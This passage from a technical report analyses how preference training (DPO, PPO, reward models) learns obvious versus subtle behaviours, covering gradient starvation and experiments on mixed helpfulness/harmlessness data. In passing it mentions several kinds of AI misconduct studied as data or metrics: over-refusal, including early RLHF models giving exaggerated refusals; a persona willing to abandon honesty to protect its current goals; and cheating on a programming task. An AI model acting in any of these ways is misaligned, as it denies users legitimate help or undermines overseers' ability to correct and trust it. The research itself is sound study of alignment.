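$$\lVert W(t) - W(0) \rVert \le 6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,D$$

This holds with high probability if the steps are small and the vectors within each group are not too scattered. Because it is an upper bound, it shows that a behaviour with low distinguishability must be learned slowly, but not that one with high distinguishability will be learned quickly. The proof of the second theorem gives a lower bound under stricter limits on the scatter. The two bounds differ by a factor of 48, so they prove the order only for behaviours that differ by more than that. The order was much clearer in measurements on Llama-2-7B, where the weights moved at a nearly constant rate for each of five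 behaviours, and faster for the more distinguishable ones.

The second theorem is about the direction of the difference between the weights for the Yes and No tokens. The choice between Yes and No depends on the dot product of this difference with the statement's vector, and the difference works best when it points along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Im and Li prove that the cosine of the angle between the two directions rises at least in proportion to $D$ and to the number of steps, but the guarantee covers only the very beginning of training. With the theorem's constants, the guaranteed rise over that whole period is at most 1/156, or about 0.006, unless the model starts out leaning towards the wrong replies.

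A third theorem is meant to turn this into a guarantee of accuracy for statements whose vectors extend far enough along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. But the required distance exceeds the maximum length the proof allows for any statement's vector, so no statement qualifies. An earlier line of the proof has a weaker condition that statements can meet. The mathematics therefore supports a claim about speed early in training, and any further claims depend on the experiments.

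### Which behaviour the first step favours

For several behaviours at once, Im and Li have an exact result, though only for the first step. Let $b_i$ be the average Yes vector of behaviour $i$ minus its average No vector. Before training every pair has a prediction error of 0.5, so the gradients simply add up, and the first update of the last layer is proportional to $\bar b$, the mean of all the $b_i$. This update widens the average reward gap of behaviour $i$ in proportion to the dot product $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Dividing by the length of $\bar b$ and by the length of the longest difference vector, $b_*$, gives the priority level of the behaviour:

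$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b \rVert \, \lVert b_* \rVert}$$

An obvious behaviour might have $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and a subtle one $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the same lengths as in the earlier example of a safety pair and a correctness pair. Their mean, (2, 0.5), has length 2.06. The obvious behaviour has a priority of 8 / (2.06 × 4) = 0.97, and the subtle one 0.5 / (2.06 × 4) = 0.06. The first step therefore helps the obvious behaviour 16 times as much as the subtle one.

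As with single pairs, vectors at right angles do not interfere, so learning the obvious behaviour does not hinder learning the subtle one here. A low priority can mean only that a behaviour is slow to learn.

If the subtle behaviour's vector has the same length but points partly against the obvious one, as with $b_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$, the mean becomes (1.75, 0.435). The obvious behaviour's priority stays at 0.97, but the subtle behaviour's falls to −0.07, so the first step makes the model worse at the subtle behaviour.

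The angles between behaviours' vectors matter more in a larger mixture. With ten behaviours, each contributes only a tenth of the mean, so a subtle behaviour's progress depends mainly on the direction of its vector relative to the others. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) reports that the average cosine similarity between ten different personas in Llama-2-7B was close to zero after removing the component that all the statement vectors share. This suggests that most behaviours are nearly at right angles to each other. However, the average was taken over statement vectors, not the difference vectors $b_i$ that determine priority.

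### The persona experiments

Im and Li used Anthropic's Persona dataset, which covers many traits, opinions and goals. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that contradict it. They first trained Llama-2-7B on five personas separately. Of these, a belief in average utilitarianism was the least distinguishable and a belief in Buddhism the most. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, whether Im and Li trained only the last layer or all parameters. When they trained all parameters, the pattern held for values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1.

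They then trained the model on two personas together. When the personas had very different priorities (acting as if it wants to help humans without caring about that, and risk seeking), the loss on the higher-priority persona fell clearly faster. The two losses fell nearly together for a pair with similar priorities (a desire to influence the world, and a belief in Islam). The same contrast appeared in Mistral-7B between an unequal pair (a desire to cooperate with other AIs, and a willingness to stop being helpful, harmless and honest in order to protect current goals) and a more equal pair (the same desire to cooperate, and strong aesthetic preferences).

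The priority formula thus predicted the right pattern in full fine-tuning, although Im and Li derived it for only a single step. But the test covered just four combinations, and nobody trained the slower persona of each combination alone, on the same number of its own examples, as a control to see whether it would have learned faster. Less distinguishable personas had already learned slowly in the separate runs, so the joint runs show that one behaviour is learned faster, but not that it slows the other.

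The task also leaves out much of what makes ordinary preference data difficult, because a one-token reply has no length, style or reasoning to judge. In the follow-up, Im and Li derive the terms through which one pair affects another for longer answers, but they don't prove a guarantee. Training also lasted only one epoch (a single pass through the data), so the curves end too early to show whether the slower persona would have caught up.

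The early advantage of easy examples also appears outside preference training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports larger gradients and faster progress on easy problems in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Why the subtle behaviour should catch up

As a pair's reward gap widens, its prediction error shrinks and so does its gradient. In the right-angle example, this makes it possible to calculate the whole course of training and not just the first step. With small steps, a gap $g$ grows at the rate $k(1-\sigma(g))$, where $k$ is proportional to the squared length of the difference vector. If the gap starts at zero, it follows that

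$$g + e^{g} = 1 + kt$$

with $k = 16$ for the obvious behaviour and $k = 1$ for the subtle one. The table gives the probability that the model assigns to the right choice. The unit of time is how long the obvious behaviour takes to reach 90%.

| Training time | Obvious behaviour | Subtle behaviour | Obvious gap divided by subtle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 57% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 97% | 72% | 3.8 |
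| 16 | 99.4% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 64 | 99.8% | 97% | 1.8 |

The subtle behaviour always needs 16 times as long to reach a given level. But the obvious one soon has little room to increase, and its lead shrinks from 33 percentage points to 2. Even when the two vectors conflict, as with $b_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$, the model's probability for the subtle behaviour dips only briefly, to 49%, and is back at 50% by the time the obvious one reaches about 85%.

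Real networks may do better than this calculation predicts, because training also changes the vectors. When Im and Li trained all parameters, the Yes and No statements generally moved farther apart and each group became more compact, even for average utilitarianism, the least distinguishable of the five personas.

The last column of the table slowly approaches 1, which is an instance of a general theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models trained with the logistic loss, on data that some linear boundary separates without error. For preference pairs, this means that some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. They proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

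$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, and its direction is called the maximum-margin direction. Late in training, a pair's error is close to $e^{-g}$, so the pairs with the smallest gaps outweigh all the others combined and fix the final direction. The easy pairs could disappear from the dataset, or appear a hundred times each, without changing it. In the right-angle example $\hat w$ is (0.25, 1), so the model ends up with four times as much weight on the subtle behaviour's direction as on the obvious one's.

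Training converges to this direction extremely slowly. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$. After a million times as much training as in the last row of the table, the gaps would still be in a ratio of 1.16. Soudry and colleagues also point out that the margin can keep improving while the validation loss rises. In that case, a developer who stops at the lowest validation loss would stop before the values finish catching up. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam can lead to a different direction.

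This end state is also not necessarily desirable, because a model large enough to fit every label will also fit the wrong ones. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among those with the smallest gaps, so training long enough for the hard pairs to dominate training also increases the influence of label errors.

There is also a statistical argument that the other values catch up, whatever order they are learned in. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the reward model can express the true scores, then with enough data the best fit recovers the true score differences, as long as the comparisons cover them. The proportions of obvious and subtle pairs affect how much data this takes, but not what the model converges to. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, that when a model is correctly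 specified, maximum likelihood does as well as any method, up to a constant factor, on data whose mix differs from the training mix.

### What could make the lead last

Im and Li describe training for only one or two epochs as standard practice, to avoid overfitting. If training in the example stops at time 4, the model assigns the right choice a probability of 97% for the obvious behaviour and 72% for the subtle one, and the subtle behaviour has no time to catch up.

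The follow-up by Im and Li gives a guarantee for a limited number of training steps. Under its conditions, the model ranks every training pair correctly even when the data contain many concepts, and the reward gaps lie within a factor of 40 of each other. They can still range from 0.027 to 1.10, which corresponds to probabilities of 51% and 75%. But the theorem assumes that all concept vectors have the same length, so it doesn't cover the imbalance between obvious and subtle behaviours. The training time it requires also grows with the number of concepts. Consistent with this, Llama-2's average reward gap grew more slowly as the number of personas rose from one to sixteen.

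**Weight decay can stop the subtle behaviour from catching up.** Many training setups include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In the right-angle example, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the weights to the summed loss makes training settle at 98% for the obvious behaviour and 84% for the subtle one, and further steps don't change these figures. The penalty limits the subtle behaviour more because it would need larger weights to reach the same probability.

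In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the original model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward gap between better and worse answers is still larger for one value than for another, that difference therefore carries over to the language model. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 20, while a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by only 1.35.

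**When the model cannot express all the right scores**, DPO settles on a compromise that weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with an example in which three answers have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, so it can raise the first answer's score only by lowering the second's by the same amount.

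If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, the best fit gives the three answers scores of about 1, −1 and 0. The model then prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with a probability of 88%, although people choose answer 2 in 73% of cases. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit ranks answer 2 first. Both results assume unlimited, correctly labelled data. A one-parameter model is an extreme case, and nobody knows how much such limits affect a model with billions of parameters.

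Disagreement between people can have a similar effect, because one score per answer cannot represent several groups with different tastes. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's ranking of two *other* answers. Unlimited data would not stop the ranking from depending on how answers are sampled. The statistical argument that values learned later will catch up therefore fails for contested values, even if the model is large enough.

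### Gradient starvation

So far the obvious and subtle behaviours have appeared in separate pairs. The model learns the subtle one less well when both differences occur in the same pair. Suppose that in every correctness pair the correct solution is also much better laid out, so that each pair has the difference vector (4, 1), where the first number stands for layout and the second for correctness. Every training step adds a multiple of (4, 1) to the weights. When the gap reaches 3, the weights are (0.71, 0.18), and the model gives the right choice a probability of 95% in every training pair.

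However, the model has learned very little about correctness. When two solutions have the same layout and only one is correct, their scores differ by 0.18, and the model gives the correct one a 54% probability of being preferred. That probability falls to 7% when the wrong solution has the better layout. More training does not help, because the direction of the weights stays the same. Learning to use layout has removed the prediction error from which the model could have learned more about correctness.

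*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in the case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), feature A starves feature B if making A stronger reduces the trained model's response to B. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose examples partly overlap. The proof assumes weight decay and a network whose parameters stay close to their starting values. If the two features occur in separate examples, they do not interact.

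A small experiment in the same paper shows how hard the effect can be to remove. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could divide them, with a margin of only 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large *outputs* restored it, because it stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature.

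So an easy safety dataset does not weaken the training signal for correctness merely by being in the mixture. The correctness pairs must also contain a cue that the model finds easy. The safety data can contribute by teaching the model to reward that cue first. For example, if careful wording marks the chosen answer in both datasets, the model can learn to reward careful wording from the safety pairs. It then scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one in many correctness pairs before it has learned anything from them about correctness.

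Pairs in which the cue favors neither response can prevent this. If some pairs have equally good layouts, their vector is (0, 1) and the maximum-margin direction also becomes (0, 1), so in the long run all the weight goes to correctness. In theory one such pair is enough, but when training lasts only one or two epochs, the number of these pairs matters a great deal.

### What recent training runs show

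Easy pairs can stop contributing to training very early. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked 98.5% of validation pairs correctly after 14% of one epoch. Most of the rejected answers lacked a reasoning section, so the model could probably tell the answers apart by format. After 20% of the epoch, the chosen answers had an implicit reward of about 95 and the rejected ones about −76. At a gap of 171, the prediction error is effectively zero. That left most of the epoch for harder pairs, but any pairs the model had learned to rank by format could teach it nothing more about the quality of the reasoning.

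Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether DPO shifts towards hard pairs as the maximum-margin theorem predicts. They trained two models on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and added up each pair's prediction error over training. If all pairs contributed equally, the tenth with the highest totals would account for 10% of the overall error.

| Model | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
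|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

The shift is real and large, but it came after the point at which many developers stop training. The timing may differ on bigger datasets, because an epoch of 1,000 pairs has few steps. With a full dataset of 61,000 pairs, the shift could well begin during the first epoch. The totals also don't distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones.

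Sasaki and Sato also examined how much two objectives rely on the same parameters, using the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each part, they selected the 1% of parameters with the largest average DPO gradients. The overlap, meaning the parameters in both sets as a share of those in either, was 19% in the smallest GPT-2 model and 11% in the next larger one. They interpret this as a sign of little interference. The overlap was much lower than in supervised fine-tuning, where it was 55% and 49%, but far higher than the roughly 0.5% expected for two unrelated sets of this size. They did not train a model on both parts together, so the figures do not show whether one objective slows the other.

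Reward models show a pattern that fits gradient starvation. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with the ordinary loss. On RM-Bench, it ranked 91.3% of pairs correctly when style favoured the right answer and 41.3% when style favoured the wrong one. They then estimated how much each training pair depended on surface cues by rewriting the chosen answer without them and measuring how much the gap between the two answers' scores changed. They gave less weight to pairs with larger changes.

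Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%, only chance level, when the estimates were updated throughout training. It fell to 38.5% when they were made before training, and a single estimate after a short warm-up also did slightly worse than the ordinary loss. The set of pairs that depend on surface cues evidently changes as the model learns. But an untrained scoring layer would give poor estimates in any case, so the comparison is weak evidence about when the dependence begins.

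The most direct evidence that one objective can hold another back comes from image generators. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, used a variant of DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several qualities at once, including how attractive an image is and how well it matches the prompt. All the qualities enter the same logistic function, so when attractiveness alone makes the model confident about a pair, the error disappears for every quality.

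The trained model beat the original in 96.0% of comparisons on attractiveness but in only 49.2% on matching the prompt. When Jang and colleagues left out individual qualities at random during training, the win rates were 91.8% on attractiveness and 57.6% on matching the prompt. The model got better at the harder quality when the easier one was sometimes missing, as gradient starvation predicts. This result applies mainly to pairs whose answers differ in several values at once, because in a mixture of separate safety and correctness pairs, each pair has its own prediction error.

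## What do models trained on mixed preference data actually learn?

If obvious pairs make a model worse at learning a subtle objective, a model trained on a mixture should do worse on that objective than one trained only on the subtle objective's pairs. Researchers have seldom made this comparison. Most of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and those two objectives differ in more than difficulty.

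### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers produced the pairs by talking with a language model and picking one of two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful answer. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* answer, which became the rejected one.

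The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures that ran from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness data in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 pairs in total. Models trained on only one objective scored far below 50% on the other. Difficulty can't explain this, because a model that hadn't learned an objective would score near 50%. The two objectives conflict directly, since a model can score well below chance only if it has learned a preference that is wrong for the other dataset. For instance, a helpful-only model presumably gives higher scores to answers that do what the user asks, even when the user is planning a bank robbery.

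Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data had good accuracy on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model first classifies the request and then applies the matching standard. Larger models seem to be better at this. Across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture as models got larger. When the researchers instead weighted harmlessness ten times as heavily in the loss, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

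Mixing preference data is not a problem in itself, at least in large models. Adding comparisons between summaries did not reduce accuracy on either the summaries or the original data. A summary can be good without being less harmless, so there is little conflict between the two datasets.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model did make more progress on the easier objective. In early runs, it gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range found in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness is easier to learn because the model may only need to recognize a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that." They partly fixed the problem by using more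 helpfulness prompts. They also blame the way they collected the labels. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned from the pairs what to avoid, but the pairs seldom contained a thoughtful refusal to imitate.

Honesty had no dataset of its own. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer honest answers but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often chose answers with broken links. On a separate test of all three values, the reward model ranked 86% of pairs correctly, and its three confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst mistake, the better answer is an admission of not knowing how American presidential elections work, and the worse one is a fluent explanation with wrong numbers. Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer themselves, so it may have looked unlike anything in the training data. The labels probably carried little information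 about this kind of honesty, in which case the strength of the training signal from each pair makes no difference.

### Fifty-four small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared mixed and separate training. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on either the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both. With three random seeds per combination, this gave 54 reward models.

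To measure what survives mixing, they defined behavioural retention. Let $C_{\text{mixed}}$ be the set of test items that the mixed model gets right, and define $C_{\text{helpful}}$ and $C_{\text{harmless}}$ in the same way for the two specialists. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

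Retention is the share of items that the mixed model gets right, among those that at least one specialist gets right. A mixed model that guessed between two answers would have a retention of about 0.5.

The table shows seven of their 25 tests, with accuracy in per cent. AlpacaEval Hard pairs a stronger model's answer to an ordinary instruction with a weaker model's answer. In the LLMBar test, the wrong answer fits a similar prompt but not the one given. The task in Focus is to pick the most on-topic of several answers, so guessing scores below 50%. XSTest has two parts, one with requests that a model should refuse and one with harmless requests that contain alarming words.

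| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar, adversarial neighbours | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.24 |
| Focus | 20.6 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 0.25 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 0.87 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.86 |
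| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.68 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on mixed preference data keep coarse behaviour, such as generic helpfulness and simple refusals, but lose subtler behaviour, such as resisting answers that only look helpful. If that were right, it would come close to showing directly that obvious differences crowd out subtle ones.

The accuracies suggest a simpler explanation, that the mixed model behaves much like the helpful-only model. In the first three rows, the two score almost the same, and the mixed model's retention is high where the helpful-only model is right and low where only the harmless-only model is. On 13 of the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed and helpful-only models are within three points of each other. By the same formula, the helpful-only model itself would have a retention of roughly 0.24 to 0.32 on the LLMBar test,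 depending on how far the two specialists' correct items overlap. So adding harmlessness data took almost nothing away from the helpful-only model on that test, but the mixed model did not pick up the harmless-only model's answers.

It is also doubtful that those answers reflected a subtle skill. The harmless-only model may simply have learned to prefer whichever answer is less forthcoming. On the easy version of AlpacaEval, it was right only 18% of the time, meaning it usually preferred answers from Alpaca 7B, a weak early model, to those from GPT-4 Turbo. The same preference would help on LLMBar, where wrong answers are often the more attractive ones, and could explain the model's 74% there, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as robustness to misleading answers.

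The refusal tests don't fit a division into coarse and subtle differences either. Both compare refusal with compliance, a very coarse difference, yet retention is 0.87 for offensive requests and 0.43 for dangerous ones. Retention for dangerous requests also depends heavily on model size. It rose from 0.18 in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 0.39 and then 0.69 in the two larger ones, though it did not rise steadily with size in GPT-2.

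On XSTest, mixing even produces a gain that retention does not capture. The harmless-only model almost always prefers refusals and the helpful-only model almost always prefers compliance, so both score close to 50% when averaged over the two parts of the test. The mixed model averages 75%. It has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, which neither specialist can do. Its retention is still below 1 because the blanket preference of one specialist or the other gives the right answer on nearly every item.

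### Dataset size as a rival explanation

The mixed model may side with helpfulness on ordinary prompts because it was trained on more helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues count 118,000 helpfulness pairs, in batches of 44,000, 52,000 and 22,000, and 44,000 harmlessness pairs, in batches of 42,000 and 2,000. The total of 162,000 is close to the 161,000 pairs that Tanwar and Atanasova used, so the mixed model was trained on about 2.7 helpfulness pairs for every harmlessness pair. This imbalance alone could tilt it towards helpfulness wherever the two disagree.

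Another possibility is that the mixed model is doing what Bai and colleagues proposed. LLMBar and AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests, so a model that recognizes them as such *should* apply what it learned from the helpfulness data. In that case, the model would have lost nothing, even though retention is low. Tanwar and Atanasova trained on the dataset in its natural proportions, so their results can't separate this explanation from the effect of unequal amounts of data. Repeating the runs with equal numbers of pairs would help distinguish the two.

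The clearest sign of real interference is the accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. In the five smaller models, the mixed version was about three to six points less accurate than the average of its two specialists. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only about one point, with the mixed version at 73.2% and the specialists at 74.5% and 73.8%. The mixed models had all the pairs that the specialists had, so a shortage of examples can't be the cause. But the accuracy figure combines both objectives, so it doesn't show which one suffered.

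It is also unclear which objective was harder. For five of the six models, the two specialists' accuracies on their own held-out pairs differ by about one point or less, and for the sixth by three. By this measure, helpfulness and harmlessness were about equally hard. But the harmlessness specialists reached similar accuracy with little more than a third as many pairs, which suggests that they learned more from each pair. HH-RLHF is a poor test case for uneven difficulty because which objective looks harder depends on the measure.

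The benchmarks are also uneven. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three people judge a sample of RewardBench pairs, who agreed with the recorded label on 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs but only 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs. A reward model may score higher on safety than on chat just because the safety test is easier. Comparing two models on the same test, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

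### Do the objectives compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause of the interference in the models' neurons. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50% (the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either), compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer.

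This overlap is weaker evidence of competition than it seems. All three kinds of model start from the same pre-trained network, and some neurons in that network are probably very active on any conversation. Those neurons would rank high for both objectives regardless of the training. A better baseline would be the overlap with the top neurons of the network before preference training.

The researchers then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed model. Without the shared neurons, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Without the neurons specific to one objective, it fell by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons clearly matter for the scores, but if the overlap is 50%, there are also about twice as many of them as in either specific group, which could explain part of the larger drop.

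Switching off a specialist's top neurons also often improved its results on the opposite objective. Tanwar and Atanasova take this to mean that these neurons suppress the other objective. However, damage of any kind tends to move accuracy towards chance. The harmless-only model's accuracy rose 27 points from 5.8% on the XSTest requests that a model should answer, and fell 27 points from 98.7% on those it should refuse. Both changes are what one would expect if its scores had just become noisier.

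In their last and more specific experiment, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons in the mixed model with those from one specialist, then with those from the other, and checked whether the two replacements moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tests. So the shared neurons seem to carry conflicting signals about refusals, where the two specialists favor opposite responses anyway. The helpfulness tests, which include all the subtle tests that the mixed model supposedly got worse at, show little sign of a conflict.

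### How little values differ within ordinary pairs

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies the stances language models express on contested subjects, whereas this report has so far used "values" to mean which answers a model's scores favour. The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and climate action, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. The drift is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage, so a drift of 0.10 towards support means that supportive answers became ten percentage points more likely.

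Large drifts came early, during supervised fine-tuning. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its neutrality hardly rose, but its support rose by 0.15. The models largely copied the stances in their training examples. Of the relevant WildChat conversations, 72% were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had refused to take a side, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

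Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which fits their DPO results, since no stance on abortion, immigration or climate action moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback. It fits the other two algorithms they tried, PPO and SimPO, less well. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model and makes much smaller updates once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and SimPO raised it by 0.27.

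They attribute the small drifts to a small value gap, meaning that the two answers in a pair hardly differ in the values they express. To check this, they compared the stances of the chosen and rejected answers in pairs from both datasets that resemble their test questions. In most pairs the stances were very similar, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone or style. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators often disagree over length. If the answers in a dataset's pairs barely differ on a value, the pairs can be easy or hard without teaching that value.

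Another possible reason is that the model sees too few relevant pairs for even a wide gap to have much effect, since most prompts in these datasets have nothing to do with immigration or abortion.

Audits of preference data partly support this account. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF with one of seven groups of values. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, well-being and peace for 6%, and justice and rights for 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and found similar results.

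Bhatia and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that chosen and rejected answers differ little in values, but the audit measures how often a value appears, not whether the two answers in a pair differ on it. A dataset could have few pairs about justice and still have a wide gap between the answers in each one. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each text. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the last answer, so in longer conversations the classifier probably never reached the part that differs. Bhatia and colleagues also cite *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) and *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) for the same point.

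A similar result comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training and skipped the later stages. The two versions were very similar in how they handled ethical dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and how often they cheated on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other companies' models.

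Preference training could still influence Gemini's values indirectly. The fine-tuning examples include answers written by models, and if earlier, fully trained models wrote them, the new model could inherit what those models learned from preferences. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, suggests that this inheritance is hard to control, because removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

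### What happens when the value gap is wide

To test whether clearer pairs would move values more, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with as wide a value gap as they could make. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts on the 11 topics and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other.

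Their appendix gives the drift for every topic. Averaged over all 11, the probability of the stance that the labels favoured changed as follows:

| Starting model | Labels favour | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, fine-tuned on WildChat | Support | +0.42 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| | Opposition | +0.49 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on WildChat | Support | +0.44 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
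| | Opposition | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3-3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| | Opposition | +0.27 | +0.02 | +0.36 |

With DPO, clear pairs can overturn the values that fine-tuning put in place. In the first Llama model, opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 in one version and support for it rose by 0.84 in the other. The effects differ widely between topics, which the averages don't show. On racism, the same model became slightly less supportive (−0.07) when the labels favoured support, perhaps because it is harder to train a model to support racism than to support immigration.

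SimPO moved the WildChat models towards support but never noticeably towards opposition. It is also unclear how much of this shift came from the wide value gap. On climate action, UltraFeedback had raised support by 0.27, and the synthetic pairs raised it by 0.24 in the first Llama model. On immigration, the figures were 0.18 and 0.15. The synthetic pairs raised support much more than UltraFeedback only on abortion (0.43 against 0.11).

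The PPO results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that clear pairs always dominate training. The WildChat models barely changed under PPO, even though they were trained on the same pairs that shifted the DPO models so much. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the drift grew when they weakened the penalty. It may also matter that PPO improves a model only through answers the model writes itself. A model that almost always stays neutral writes few opposing answers for the reward model to score highly. DPO avoids this problem because its training pairs already contain opposing answers written by another model.

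A clear pair can therefore strongly affect a reward model but barely affect the language model trained with that reward model. Bhatia and colleagues measured only the language models' answers, so the reward models may well have learned the favoured stance perfectly.

But PPO doesn't always preserve the earlier values, as the last row of the table shows. The model fine-tuned on Alpaca moved by 0.36 towards opposition, more than with DPO, and by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. Since this model took sides more readily from the start, PPO may have had more varied answers to work with. However, the appendix prints exactly the same drifts for a Qwen model fine-tuned on Alpaca, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which.

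The ranking of the algorithms is also uncertain because DPO ran with a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's lead could come from taking larger steps, though learning rates aren't fully comparable across the algorithms. The researchers took these settings from earlier work. They varied the strength of the penalty in PPO and DPO and the margin in SimPO, but a fair comparison would need a range of learning rates for each algorithm.

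### Difficulty, amount of data and conflict

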